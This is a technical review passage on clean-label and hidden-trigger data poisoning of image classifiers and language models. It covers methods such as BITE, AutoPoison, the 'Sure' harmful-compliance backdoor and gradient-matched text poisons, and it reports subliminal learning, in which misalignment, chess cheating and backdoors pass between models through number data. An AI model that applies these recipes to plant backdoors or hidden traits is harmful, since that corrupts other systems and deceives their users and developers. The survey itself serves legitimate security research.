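Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the from-scratch benchmark and measured an average success rate of 30%, compared with 26% in Schwarzschild and colleagues' table. The whole difference comes from MobileNetV2, where Geiping and colleagues measured 36% and Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 25%. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded only 8% of the time on VGG11. Using six surrogates, two of each victim architecture, raised that to 35% and the overall average to 41%. Including the victim architectures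 among the surrogates therefore removed most of the weakness against other architectures, but this assumes the attacker can guess which architectures the victim might use.

For hidden-trigger backdoors, the closest match to the benchmark's conditions is Souri and colleagues' own test with 500 poisons at 8/255, where their attack succeeded 37% of the time on ResNet-18. Their patch was 8×8 pixels instead of 5×5, which makes the task easier, but the older hidden-trigger attack had a success rate of zero on that architecture in the benchmark.

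*Checkerboard* contains the broadest recent comparison, covering nine earlier clean-label attacks. It reran them with the same number of poisons and the same perturbation bound, except for the attribute trigger, which uses a generative model to edit the content of a picture and has no pixel bound. Attacks that needed a surrogate got one with the victim's architecture, which is a generous assumption. With 20 poisons on CIFAR-10 and a bound of 10/255, five of the nine succeeded less than 1% of the time. The attribute trigger was the best of the nine at 35%, while the checkerboard pattern reached 96%.

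A second comparison in the same paper gave very different results. With 500 poisons and each attack in its published setting, five of the nine attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Barni and colleagues' sine wave rose from 0.4% in the first comparison to 92.5%. The old and new attacks therefore differ mostly in how many poisons they need. The researchers who chose the small budget for the first comparison also invented the checkerboard attack, which works well at that budget.

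Results also change with the dataset. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 520 poisons, COMBAT reached 58%, the checkerboard 84% and the attribute trigger 93%. Making the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time raised COMBAT to 85% and the checkerboard to 98%, so a comparison has to fix trigger strength at test time as well as in training.

Using the published settings doesn't guarantee the published result. *Checkerboard* got 50% from Narcissus with 500 poisons, while Zeng and colleagues had reported 97% with 25. *Checkerboard* found the sine wave more effective than Huynh and colleagues had, who measured 69% with 2,500 poisons, five times as many as *Checkerboard* used. Differences in trigger strength, target class and training could explain some of this, but someone who read only one of these papers would misjudge how reliable the figures are.

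Papers still don't share a common protocol for comparing attacks. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, published three months before *Checkerboard*, poisons 20% of the target class for every attack it compares and runs Narcissus with a perturbation limit of 8/255. On the full CIFAR-10 set, 20% of a class would be 1,000 images, fifty times as many as *Checkerboard* poisons.

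*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks: A Survey* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 attacks on image classifiers and proposes a standardised framework for reporting experiments, intended to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The field needs one because, as the experiments above show, a success rate means little without the number of poisons, the sizes of the class and the dataset, the trigger's strength in training and at test time, the layers the victim retrained, the augmentation, and the architectures used by the attacker and the victim.

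### What the attacker must know

Yasur and colleagues also compare attacks by what the attacker is assumed to know and by whether the attack is feasible in practice. They consider the threat most relevant where training data comes from untrusted, outsourced or distributed sources. They first classify attacks as trigger-containing or trigger-free. "Trigger-free" presumably refers to the poisoned samples, as "hidden-trigger" does.

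*DFB* (2023) proposes a clean-label attack that needs no training data, only the name of the target class. It lists Turner and colleagues' and Saha and colleagues' attacks as needing training data from all classes, and Narcissus as needing data from only the target class. This overstates the data needed for Saha and colleagues' single-source attack, which uses pictures from two classes. But that attack also needs the victim's own pre-trained network, which is harder to get than the data.

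The table compares the main attacks. All of them require the attacker to get altered pictures into the training set, usually in the target class.

| Attack | What the attacker needs to make the poisons | Trigger in the training data | Works on models trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-to-classify images | Data similar to the victim's, from all classes | Yes | Yes, but not with a very faint patch |
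| Sine wave | Target-class pictures | Yes | Yes, with hundreds of poisons |
| Narcissus | Target-class pictures and related public images | Yes | Yes, though reruns disagree on how well |
| COMBAT | Pictures from every class | Yes | Yes |
| Checkerboard pattern | Target-class pictures | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden trigger by feature collision | The victim's pre-trained network, source-class and target-class pictures | No | Almost never |
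| Sleeper Agent | Data similar to the victim's and, for the best results, the architecture | No | Yes |
| Physical hidden trigger | The victim's architecture and photographs of the source class with the object | No | Tested only with fine-tuning |
| Feature collision (targeted) | The victim's pre-trained network and the chosen input | No trigger exists | Almost never |
| MetaPoison (targeted) | Data for training many surrogates and the chosen input | No trigger exists | Yes |
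| Gradient matching (targeted) | One trained network, which can be public, and the chosen input | No trigger exists | Yes |

An attacker needs more resources to keep the trigger out of the training data. Every hidden-trigger attack in the table requires a network similar to the victim's or enough data to train one, while the attacks that can work with only target-class images all put the trigger in the training images.

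Getting enough poisons into the data may be harder than making them. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 pictures per class. An attacker who controls one popular website might therefore reach about a tenth of a class, which is the share the benchmark allows. In ImageNet, a tenth of a class is only 0.01% of the training set. The ImageNet attacks of Geiping and colleagues and of Souri and colleagues used five to ten times that. *Checkerboard* poisoned 40% of the target class on its ImageNet subset, but its 20 poisons on CIFAR-10 are only 0.4% of one class. An attacker could also run several websites, and a supplier hired to photograph a whole class would have no such limit.

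### Conditions that few experiments cover

The datasets in these comparisons are small. The largest in *Checkerboard* has about 163,000 pictures, and the largest in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, Tiny-ImageNet, has 100,000. Individual attacks have worked on the full ImageNet, which has over a million. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite Open Images, with about 9 million examples, and a collection of Amazon products, with 233 million, as the kind of scraped dataset that makes poisoning a concern. Since larger datasets strengthen some attacks and weaken others, results on 50,000 pictures are a poor basis for predicting how attacks would perform on datasets that large.

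Most of the comparisons also leave out newer architectures. The benchmark's victim models are ResNet, VGG and MobileNet. *Checkerboard* fine-tuned every layer of ConvNeXt-S and Swin-T on its ImageNet subset, and its attack succeeded 85% of the time on ConvNeXt-S and 79% on Swin-T. Both networks had already learned the subset's 100 classes in pre-training, so the test does not cover fine-tuning a model on new classes. *Checkerboard* did not run the nine rival attacks on these networks. On two transformers trained from scratch, its attack needed 100 poisons instead of 20 to reach success rates of 54% and 76%.

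## Correctly labelled poisons in text classification and instruction tuning

An attacker can change every pixel of a picture slightly without anyone noticing, but words are discrete, so every edit to a text is visible. A single added "not" can also make a correct label wrong. A text poison therefore has to read naturally and keep its label correct. Gradient descent on the input doesn't work directly, because a small step along the gradient usually doesn't land on a word. Attackers instead generate candidate edits, often with a language model, and keep the ones that help the attack most.

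### From single inputs to trigger words

*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan et al., 2022) applies feature collision to text. Its poisons are natural, correctly labelled sentences that lie close to one chosen input in feature space. The attack finds them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies sentences and keeps the best, instead of gradient descent. Despite its title, the paper describes targeted poisoning, not a backdoor.

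Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, built a backdoor whose trigger is a collection of ordinary words. In any dataset, some words appear in one class more often than chance would predict, and a classifier learns to treat them as evidence for that class. BITE strengthens these correlations. Let p₀ be the share of all training texts that belong to the target class. If a word w appears in n texts, and a share p of those belong to the target class, its z-score is

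z(w) = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose half the film reviews in a dataset are positive, and a word appears in 100 reviews, 60 of them positive. The word's z-score is 0.1/0.05 = 2. If the attacker inserts the word into another 44 positive reviews, the score rises to 5.3.

The attacker can edit only some of the target-class texts and proceeds as follows:

1. Use a language model to list the words that would fit at each position in these texts, and discard edits that are unlikely or change the meaning too much.
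2. For every word, calculate the z-score it would have after all the edits that introduce it.
3. Make the edits for the word with the highest score, then repeat with the remaining words until none can reach a positive score.

At test time, the attacker goes through the same list of words and inserts as many as fit.

Gupta and colleagues poisoned 1% of each training set and fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, on it. BITE succeeded 62.8% of the time on SST-2, a set of 6,920 sentences from film reviews, 79.1% on hate-speech detection and 47.6% on recognising emotions in tweets. A rival attack that uses an unusual sentence structure as its trigger reached 30.9%, 78.3% and 33.2% on the same tasks. But BITE needs word counts from the whole training set. When the attacker could see only the texts they contributed, its success rate on SST-2 fell to 32.3%. Some of BITE's success may not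 come from the poisons, because it starts from correlations that a clean model would also learn.

The edits don't always preserve the label. Human raters gave BITE's poisons 0.78 for label consistency and those of the sentence-structure attack only 0.62.

### Rewriting texts so that they are harder to classify

In *Kallima*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022) adapt Turner and colleagues' image method to text. They mask each word of a target-class text in turn and measure how much this lowers the probability that several surrogate models assign to the correct class. Starting with the word whose masking lowers it most, they substitute words of similar meaning until the probability has fallen by a set amount or they have changed half the words. Then they insert the trigger.

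In one news headline, two substitutions lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.995 to 0.697. The model still classified the headline correctly. In the simplified model used earlier for images, however, the pull on the trigger's weight is one minus this probability, so it rises more than fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.30.

The table shows success rates on SST-2 with 10% of the target class poisoned, or about 350 sentences.

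| Trigger | Correct labels, trigger only | Correct labels, Kallima | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered character in a word | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Rare word | 56% | 99% | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 67% | 80% | 81% |

The fixed-sentence trigger works almost as well without the rewriting, so simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled examples can work much better in text than Turner and colleagues found in images. In text, the trigger and the rewriting can also interfere with each other because they may change the same words, which is mostly not a problem in images. When Chen and colleagues inserted the trigger first, the rewriting removed 18% of the rare-word triggers.

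When a model reads an instruction along with the text, an attacker can also put the trigger in the instruction. In ProAttack (2023), Zhao and colleagues used the prompt itself as the trigger. The poisons are target-class training examples with one particular prompt, while the other examples have a different prompt, and all the labels are correct. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar attack that rewrites instructions, for example in biblical style, and leaves the responses unchanged.

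### Choosing texts that are already hard

As with images, an attacker can skip the rewriting and add the trigger to texts that are already hard for a model to classify. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) trained a surrogate model, ranked the target-class texts by the probability it gave to their correct label, and poisoned those with the lowest probabilities. Their experiments combined four triggers, four victim models and three datasets: SST-2, a hate-speech set of 7,703 texts and 22,500 longer film reviews from IMDB. They poisoned 2% of each training set, or between 138 and 450 texts.

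Over all 48 combinations, the average success rate was 42.2% with random texts and 67.7% with the hardest ones. Texts on which the surrogate was close to undecided gave 53% to 55%. But in six of the 48 random runs, the success rate was zero and the clean accuracy was always 50% on SST-2 or 86.0% on hate speech. Those models had probably failed to train and gave every text the same label. Without these six, the averages are 48% and 68%, so the gain shrinks from about 25 points to about 20. The gain also depends on the victim model. On an LSTM, an older type of network trained from scratch, the average rose only from 58% to 61%.

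Kirci and Gursoy conclude that older triggers placed in hard texts can outperform BITE. Their best results mostly come from nonsense words and fixed sentences, which Gupta and colleagues left out of their comparison because these triggers are easy to notice. With BERT as the victim model, the two subtler triggers (biblical style and unusual sentence structure) outperformed BITE on IMDB but did worse on the other two datasets.

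*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes clean-label poisoning at a 1% rate as challenging. Its method improves the success rate by adding a term to the training loss, which an attacker who controls only the data can't do.

### Instruction tuning with classification labels

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a language model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with an example response. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether poisons in a few tasks could affect tasks outside the training data. They wanted the model to judge any text positively if it mentioned a certain name.

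They chose poisons by considering a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each phrase. If s is the score for "positive" and x the number of times the name appears, the gradient for the name's weight is

∂L/∂w = −x / (1 + eˢ)

Since 1/(1 + eˢ) equals 1 − p, this is the earlier formula for image triggers with a count in place of a yes-or-no value. The best clean-label poison therefore repeats the trigger name and is truly positive, but looks negative to a model. Wan and colleagues replaced other people's names in existing datasets with the trigger, then searched for such texts.

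Many of the highest-scoring texts were mislabelled in the original data, and the researchers removed them by hand. A fully automatic search for the hardest texts, like Kirci and Gursoy's, may therefore produce some poisons that are not clean-label.

For the dirty-label version, Wan and colleagues labelled strongly negative texts as positive. They inserted poisons into five of ten training datasets, which had about 5,000 examples in total, and tested the model on negative texts from 13 other datasets. With 100 poisons, the model misclassified 92.8% of these texts in the dirty-label attack and 55.6% in the clean-label attack. The clean-label rate rose to 71.6% with 200 poisons and 77.6% with 400, still below the dirty-label rate with 100. The smallest model, with 770 million parameters, misclassified only 24.8% with 100 clean-label poisons.

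### What counts as a correct answer in free text

In these experiments, the correct response was still one of a few labels. An open question has many acceptable answers, so a reviewer can't check a poisoned response against a single correct answer. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) count a poison as clean-label if its response is meaningful and grammatical and seems acceptable to a person who inspects it.

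In AutoPoison, a method from Shu and colleagues, the attacker prompts another language model to answer an ordinary instruction in a way that shows the desired behaviour. The attacker then pairs the answer with the original instruction and discards the prompt that produced it. Shu and colleagues tested two behaviours: mentioning a fast-food brand and refusing harmless requests with a plausible excuse. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 examples. The share of answers that mentioned the brand grew with the number of poisoned examples, and larger models were more susceptible. There is no trigger, so the behaviour can appear in answers to any user.

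The poisoned answers read more smoothly than answers into which the researchers had simply inserted the brand name. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was 4.86 for AutoPoison, 7.38 for simple insertion and 3.90 for clean answers. But fluency is a weaker standard than correctness. An answer about dinner parties that mentions a restaurant chain may be good, whereas a refusal to explain how airplanes fly is a bad answer however well it reads. A reviewer who checks whether the response helps the user should reject the refusals.

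### One-word compliance

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) reduced the poisoned response to a single harmless word. They added a trigger word to requests that the model normally refuses and paired them with "Sure". The training data also contained an equal number of harmful requests paired with refusals, plus ordinary instructions. None of the responses contained harmful content.

They used between 5 and 250 poisons for two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and up to 400 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Above about 50 poisons, the Llama models began almost every answer to a triggered request with "Sure" and gave harmful content in 60% to 80% of cases. Without the trigger, the rate for the smaller model stayed below 15%. The threshold was similar for training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

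GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure", but wrote nothing after it. Tan and colleagues think its safety training separates agreeing to a request from providing the content. The model may also have learned the training response more exactly, including where it ends.

Tan and colleagues call their poisons "benign-label" instead of clean-label. They define a clean-label attack as one that adds a trigger and leaves the original output unchanged, and a benign-label attack as one that replaces the output with a safe, cooperative one. The distinction matters because "Sure" is harmless as text but is the wrong response to a harmful request. A content filter would pass it, but a reviewer who also read the request might not. They also ran a version in which all the training requests were harmless, which removes this mismatch. That version needed about 150 poisons to produce "Sure" reliably, and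 the smaller Llama model then gave harmful content about 20% of the time with the trigger and 5% without it.

### Whether the number or the share of poisons matters

Tan and colleagues' threshold of 50 poisons was 5% of their smallest training set and 0.5% of their largest, which suggests that the number of poisons matters more than their share of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

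With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack failed with 100 documents. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could have offset the extra clean data, so Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text, with similar results.

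They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate for a given number of poisons. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data after the poisoning weakened a backdoor, so the order of the data can also matter.

The number of poisons required differs greatly between behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden command to one of its tools. In 161 training runs on one model, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisons, even when poisons made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisons. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that a backdoor that makes a model misclassify text had a success rate at or near 100% on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters,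 but only 2% to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B.

A backdoor planted with only a few poisons may also not survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data left a backdoor that worked on 20% of prompts after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, if the attacker could try each prompt 32 times. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. These are single training runs, and a lower rate also means fewer poisons unless the dataset grows, so they don't show that the share of poisons matters rather than their number.

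None of these studies settles the question for strictly clean-label poisons. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contain the gibberish, and their fine-tuning poisons contain harmful answers. If the labels are correct, additional clean data might make the poisoned texts easier to classify by their content, which would weaken the trigger. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' image experiments, the effect of dataset size varied across clean-label attacks.

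### Ten poisons in a thousand

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, measured how much damage a few natural-looking poisoned responses can do. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The attack has no trigger phrase. It aims to make the model mention an item the attacker chose, such as a year or a country, whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a poem. One language model wrote the poisoned responses, and another rated how naturally they included the chosen item.

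For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective of 16 versions of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, with a maximum of 91.5%. The average over all versions and models was 38.8%. On two story-writing tasks, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%. The chosen item appeared in only about 0.5% of responses to other tasks, and scores on standard tests of ability barely changed.

The design of the poisons mattered more than the size of the model. When each poisoned response mentioned a fixed item five times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. Models could also learn a category from a few examples. After training on ten poisons containing seven different years, they produced an average of 39 different years from the attacker's list, but they did not generalise this way to people's names. Longer responses were harder to poison, with success rates of 33.7% at 100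 words and 11.4% at 1,000.

The 1% poisoning rate understates the attacker's control over the targeted task. The ordinary examples came from other tasks, so the ten poisons were the only examples of the targeted task in the fine-tuning data. The attack might be much harder if the dataset also contained many clean poems. In the versions with a fixed item, the training responses also showed that item in capital letters, which a human reviewer could easily notice.

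The training method made an even larger difference. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, and 4.7% when the victim fine-tuned all the parameters. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the signal from the poisons. But they used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, which could explain part of the gap.

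## Language-model poisoning when the behaviour is absent from the training text

The attacks on language models described so far put at least part of the planted behaviour into the training text, such as a trigger word, a compliant "Sure" or a brand name, but this may not be necessary. Some poisons change the model's parameters in much the same way as a text that the attacker leaves out would. Others come from a second model that already has the behaviour but writes about something else. A model may also learn the behaviour by generalising from related examples. The terms "clean-label" and "hidden-trigger", which come from image classification, fit some of these attacks better than others.

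### Poisons that omit the trigger phrase

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tried to make a sentiment classifier label any text positive if it contained a chosen phrase, such as the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die". An attacker could simply add negative sentences about the film to the training data with the label "positive", but a victim who notices the misclassifications could find those sentences by searching for the title. Wallace and colleagues therefore replaced the title in the added sentences with other words that have a similar effect on training.

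They simulated one training step, much as MetaPoison simulates two for images, and searched for poisons that would lower the attacker's loss. This loss is low when the model labels sentences about the film "positive". As in gradient matching, the search favours poisons whose gradients align with the gradient of the attacker's loss.

Because words are discrete, the search replaces whole tokens (words or pieces of words):

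1. Start with a negative sentence that contains the title, labelled "positive".
2. Compute how the attacker's loss after the simulated step depends on the embedding of one token, the list of numbers that represents it in the model.
3. Use this to estimate the effect of every possible replacement, and run the model on the 50 most promising.
4. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss, and continue until no token of the title is left.

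With 50 of these poisons among 67,439 training examples, the classifier labelled 49% of negative sentences about the film "positive". Poisons that kept the title succeeded 100% of the time. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Many of the poisons were further from the film sentences in feature space than ordinary training examples were, so feature collision can't be the whole explanation.

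The method also worked on text-generation models, but less well. With 150 poisons, nearly 20% of one model's continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative. A translation model turned the German for "iced coffee" into "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time, though Wallace and colleagues let the poisons in that experiment contain the word "coffee".

The sentiment attack is hidden-trigger but not clean-label. One of its poisons, "a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time", is labelled "positive", although the text is negative as far as it makes sense. The iPhone poisons have no labels and contain open insults to other products, so they hide the trigger but not the behaviour.

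### A secret prompt and response

*Winter Soldier*, from June 2025, keeps both the trigger and the response out of the training data. It is meant to let the owner of a text collection check whether someone has trained a language model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens as the trigger and a secret response of one, five or ten random tokens. A model trained on the collection should give that response to the prompt.

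If x is the secret prompt, y the secret response and z a poison, the owner looks for a z that maximises

cos( ∇[−log p(y | x)], ∇[−log p(z)] )

This is the cosine objective from gradient matching, with the secret pair in place of the mislabelled image. To make z adjustable, the researchers gave each position in it a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They fed the model the average of the token embeddings at each position, weighted by these probabilities, optimised the probabilities by gradient descent, and then sampled real tokens from them.

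They then trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens. The poisons made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and did not noticeably change benchmark scores. In one experiment the share was 0.003%, or about 150,000 of 5 billion tokens, including repeats.

To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's ℓ most likely guesses. The owner drew the response at random from V tokens, so a model that has never seen the data includes the right token with probability ℓ/V. With 20 guesses from 50,000 tokens, this is 0.0004. The probability of getting all five tokens of a response right by chance is

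(20/50,000)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

When only some tokens match, the owner uses the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of a match at least that good by chance. With four secrets of five tokens each, this probability was 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for the largest model, which corresponds to about 17 of the 20 tokens matching. The calculation holds for any untainted model because the owner chooses the responses at random.

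Planting the secret pair directly in the data worked even better, but a developer could suppress it by stopping the model from repeating its training text word for word. That defence would not suppress a secret planted indirectly. The researchers also scattered pairs of tokens, one from the prompt and one from the response, through random text. In a test with one-token responses, the probability of getting the result by chance was 10⁻⁴ at best, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for gradient matching, so the optimised poisons do more than put the right tokens near each other.

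However, the poison printed in the paper does contain part of the secret. It repeats several tokens from the end of the secret sequence, including the pair "Hop Walter". It also reads as gibberish, and a standard quality filter would remove it. "Clean-label" has no exact meaning in pretraining, where every next token acts as the label, but gibberish would fail even a loose definition that required only plausible text. "Hidden-trigger" does apply, since the full prompt never appears in the training text. The owner has to know the suspect model's architecture and tokenizer, although poisons made on one model size also worked on the others.

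### Subliminal learning

An attacker may not need to optimise any text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a "teacher" model can pass a trait to a "student" model that trains on data the teacher wrote, even when the data is unrelated to the trait. They call this subliminal learning.

In the main experiment of "Subliminal Learning", GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was told that it loved owls and asked to continue sequences of numbers. Every answer that was not a plain list of numbers was discarded, and a fresh copy of the same model, the student, was trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers for ten epochs. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a copy of the model without the owl prompt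 showed no comparable shift.

Harmful traits also transferred. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models give hostile or violent answers to unrelated questions. They had this teacher write number sequences and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers. The rate was about 8% when the teacher wrote solutions to maths problems instead and they filtered out wrong answers and signs of misalignment.

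The student has to start from the same model as the teacher, or one very close to it. Traits did not reliably pass between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their initial parameters. Putting the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them had no effect. Both results suggest the numbers don't contain a message that any capable model could decode.

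A theorem in the article helps to explain why the starting point matters. Suppose that both models start with the same parameters and the teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss, changing its parameters by Δ. The student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Let J be the derivative of the outputs on those inputs with respect to the parameters, so that the two models' outputs differ by about J·Δ. If the student minimises the squared difference, its own parameters change by

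Δ_S = α·Jᵀ·J·Δ

where α depends on the step size. The inner product of Δ and Δ_S is α·‖J·Δ‖², which can't be negative. Unless it is exactly zero, the student's step also lowers the teacher's loss, whatever the inputs were. If the models started from different parameters, the teacher's change would have no such meaning for the student. But the theorem covers one small step and a student that sees the teacher's full outputs, whereas the owl student trained for ten epochs on sampled text.

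This data meets the clean-label standard because a list of numbers is a correct answer to a request for numbers. The data contains no trigger and the trait appears for every user, so the basic effect is neither a backdoor nor a hidden-trigger attack. Cloud and colleagues also distinguish the effect from clean-label poisoning because it isn't targeted and needs no optimised data.

### Competing explanations

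Researchers still disagree about how the numbers transmit the trait. One early idea was that the model's output layer entangles certain number tokens with certain animals, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that later work found the trait can transfer without this mechanism and traced most of the signal to a small fraction of the tokens.

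Hadley and Gultepe think that accidental connections in the model's weights carry the trait from teacher to student. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if the trait travelled through meaningful associations, such as a cat's nine lives. This shows that accidental connections can carry a trait, but not that they carry all of it in a model without added noise.

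*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) instead describes what the student learns. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model towards some behaviour when added to its internal activations. On this account, an instruction to love owls acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and the student learns to reproduce that vector. Students of steered teachers always learned the vector, even when the trait did not show in their answers. Hadley and Gultepe found the same for steered teachers, but not for teachers given a written instruction, which is the original set-up.

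Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a single steering vector can reproduce everything a student model learns. They taught a Qwen model, the teacher, to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to unrelated instructions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, and a steering vector trained directly on the task explained 39%. When they shifted every input by half a unit, the student still explained 29% but the vector only 11%. So a single vector at one layer does not fully reproduce what this student learned, even if it describes simpler traits well.

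Other work asks how such a weak signal builds up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure how much more likely a response r to a prompt p becomes when the model has an instruction s that describes the trait:

G = log P(r | s, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p)

G can be negative for a single response, but its average over text written by the biased teacher can't be. G barely predicted the effect of training on one example, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by G and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of that increase must come from comparing group averages instead of single examples, but it fits the idea that many small effects add up. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) similarly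 treats the student's training as estimating the teacher's steering vector from noisy data. Most demonstrations have used tens of thousands of examples.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) observed transfer when they trained all the parameters of a Gemma model. The transfer disappeared in later epochs in most of those runs, so LoRA may make the effect more stable without being necessary for it.

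### Passing on a backdoor through numbers

A backdoor is harder to pass on than a preference such as a love of owls because the student has to learn both the behaviour and when to show it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then had the teacher generate number sequences, kept the half that were most likely under the teacher relative to the original model (about 90,000), and trained students on them.

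The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and 0.0% of prompts with a man's name or no name. On prompts with a woman's name, the rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students, while their teachers averaged 95.5%. The students also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teachers had not trained on.

These students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities as well as the text it wrote. A company copying its own model could realistically train this way, but an attacker who can only supply text cannot pass on those probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on text alone, using 4.5 million sequences. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training.

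This comes closest to a strict clean-label, hidden-trigger backdoor in a language model. Each answer is a valid list of numbers, and the data contains no names or French. But as an attack, it needs an enormous amount of text and a victim model that starts from the attacker's base model. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass a different skill, letter counting, from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model, the student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

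They also steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game that a model can win only by hacking. Students trained on its number sequences, again with the teacher's probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make such a backdoor work. They told a Qwen3-8B teacher to answer only in German and asked it for number sequences in prompts that began with the user name "Michael". The original model wrote the clean sequences for users with other names or no name. They then measured how often students answered ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael.

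| Training data | German answers to "Michael" |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 poisoned sequences | 0% |
| The same 5,000, with as many training steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned sequences | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean sequences | 72.0% |

Student models trained on the mixture never answered in German when the prompt contained another name or no name. With the training set fixed at 30,000 sequences, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all of it was poisoned.

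Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Let w be the weight the student gives to the task (writing number lists) as a sign that it should speak German, and v the weight it gives to the name. The n_p poisoned examples contain both the task and the name, while the n_c clean examples contain only the task. The student in effect minimises

n_p·(1 − w − v)² + n_c·w² + a·w² + c·v²

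The last two terms keep the student close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of the input and the model has to change more to respond to it. The solution for the name is

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give v = 0.03. The student associates German with the number-list task, so the behaviour never appears on ordinary questions, which don't involve number lists. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises v to 0.76 because they teach the student not to associate German with number lists, so it associates German with the name instead.

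Clean data has the opposite role in clean-label image attacks, where clean bird images help the model learn to predict the label without the trigger. Here the clean examples share the task but lack the trait. They also have to resemble the poisons, since replacing them with general instruction data brought the German rate back to 0%.

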